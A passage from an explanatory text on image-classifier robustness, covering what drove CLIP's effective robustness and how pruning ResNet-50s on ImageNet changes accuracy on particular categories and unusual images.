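CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in size, architecture, data and training method, so this comparison could not identify the cause. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tested possible causes one at a time. They varied the number of images, their source, the use of captions and the loss function, none of which appears in a count of parameters, layers or operations. The variety of the training images accounted for most of the effective robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

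### What pruning does to particular images

Pruning can remove most of a large network's weights with little change in top-1 accuracy, but an average over 1000 categories can hide large changes in individual ones. Each category has 50 validation images. If the pruned network classifies ten fewer images correctly in each of 25 categories and ten more in each of another 25, accuracy falls by 20 points in the first group and rises by 20 in the second, while overall accuracy stays the same.

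Sara Hooker and colleagues looked for such changes in 2019. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, including ResNet-50s on ImageNet, to distinguish the effect of pruning from random variation between runs. Some categories lost significantly more accuracy than the network as a whole, while others lost less or improved. The number of affected categories grew with the share of weights removed.

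They also looked for images on which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 full ones. Many of these images were unusual examples of their category, contained several objects or had a doubtful label. Both kinds of network did much worse on them than on ordinary images. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

For a user whose images resemble the rare cases, a pruned network may be a much worse choice than its top-1 accuracy suggests. Users can check for this with Hooker and colleagues' method, comparing the predictions of several pruned and unpruned networks on each image and having a person inspect the images on which the two groups disagree.
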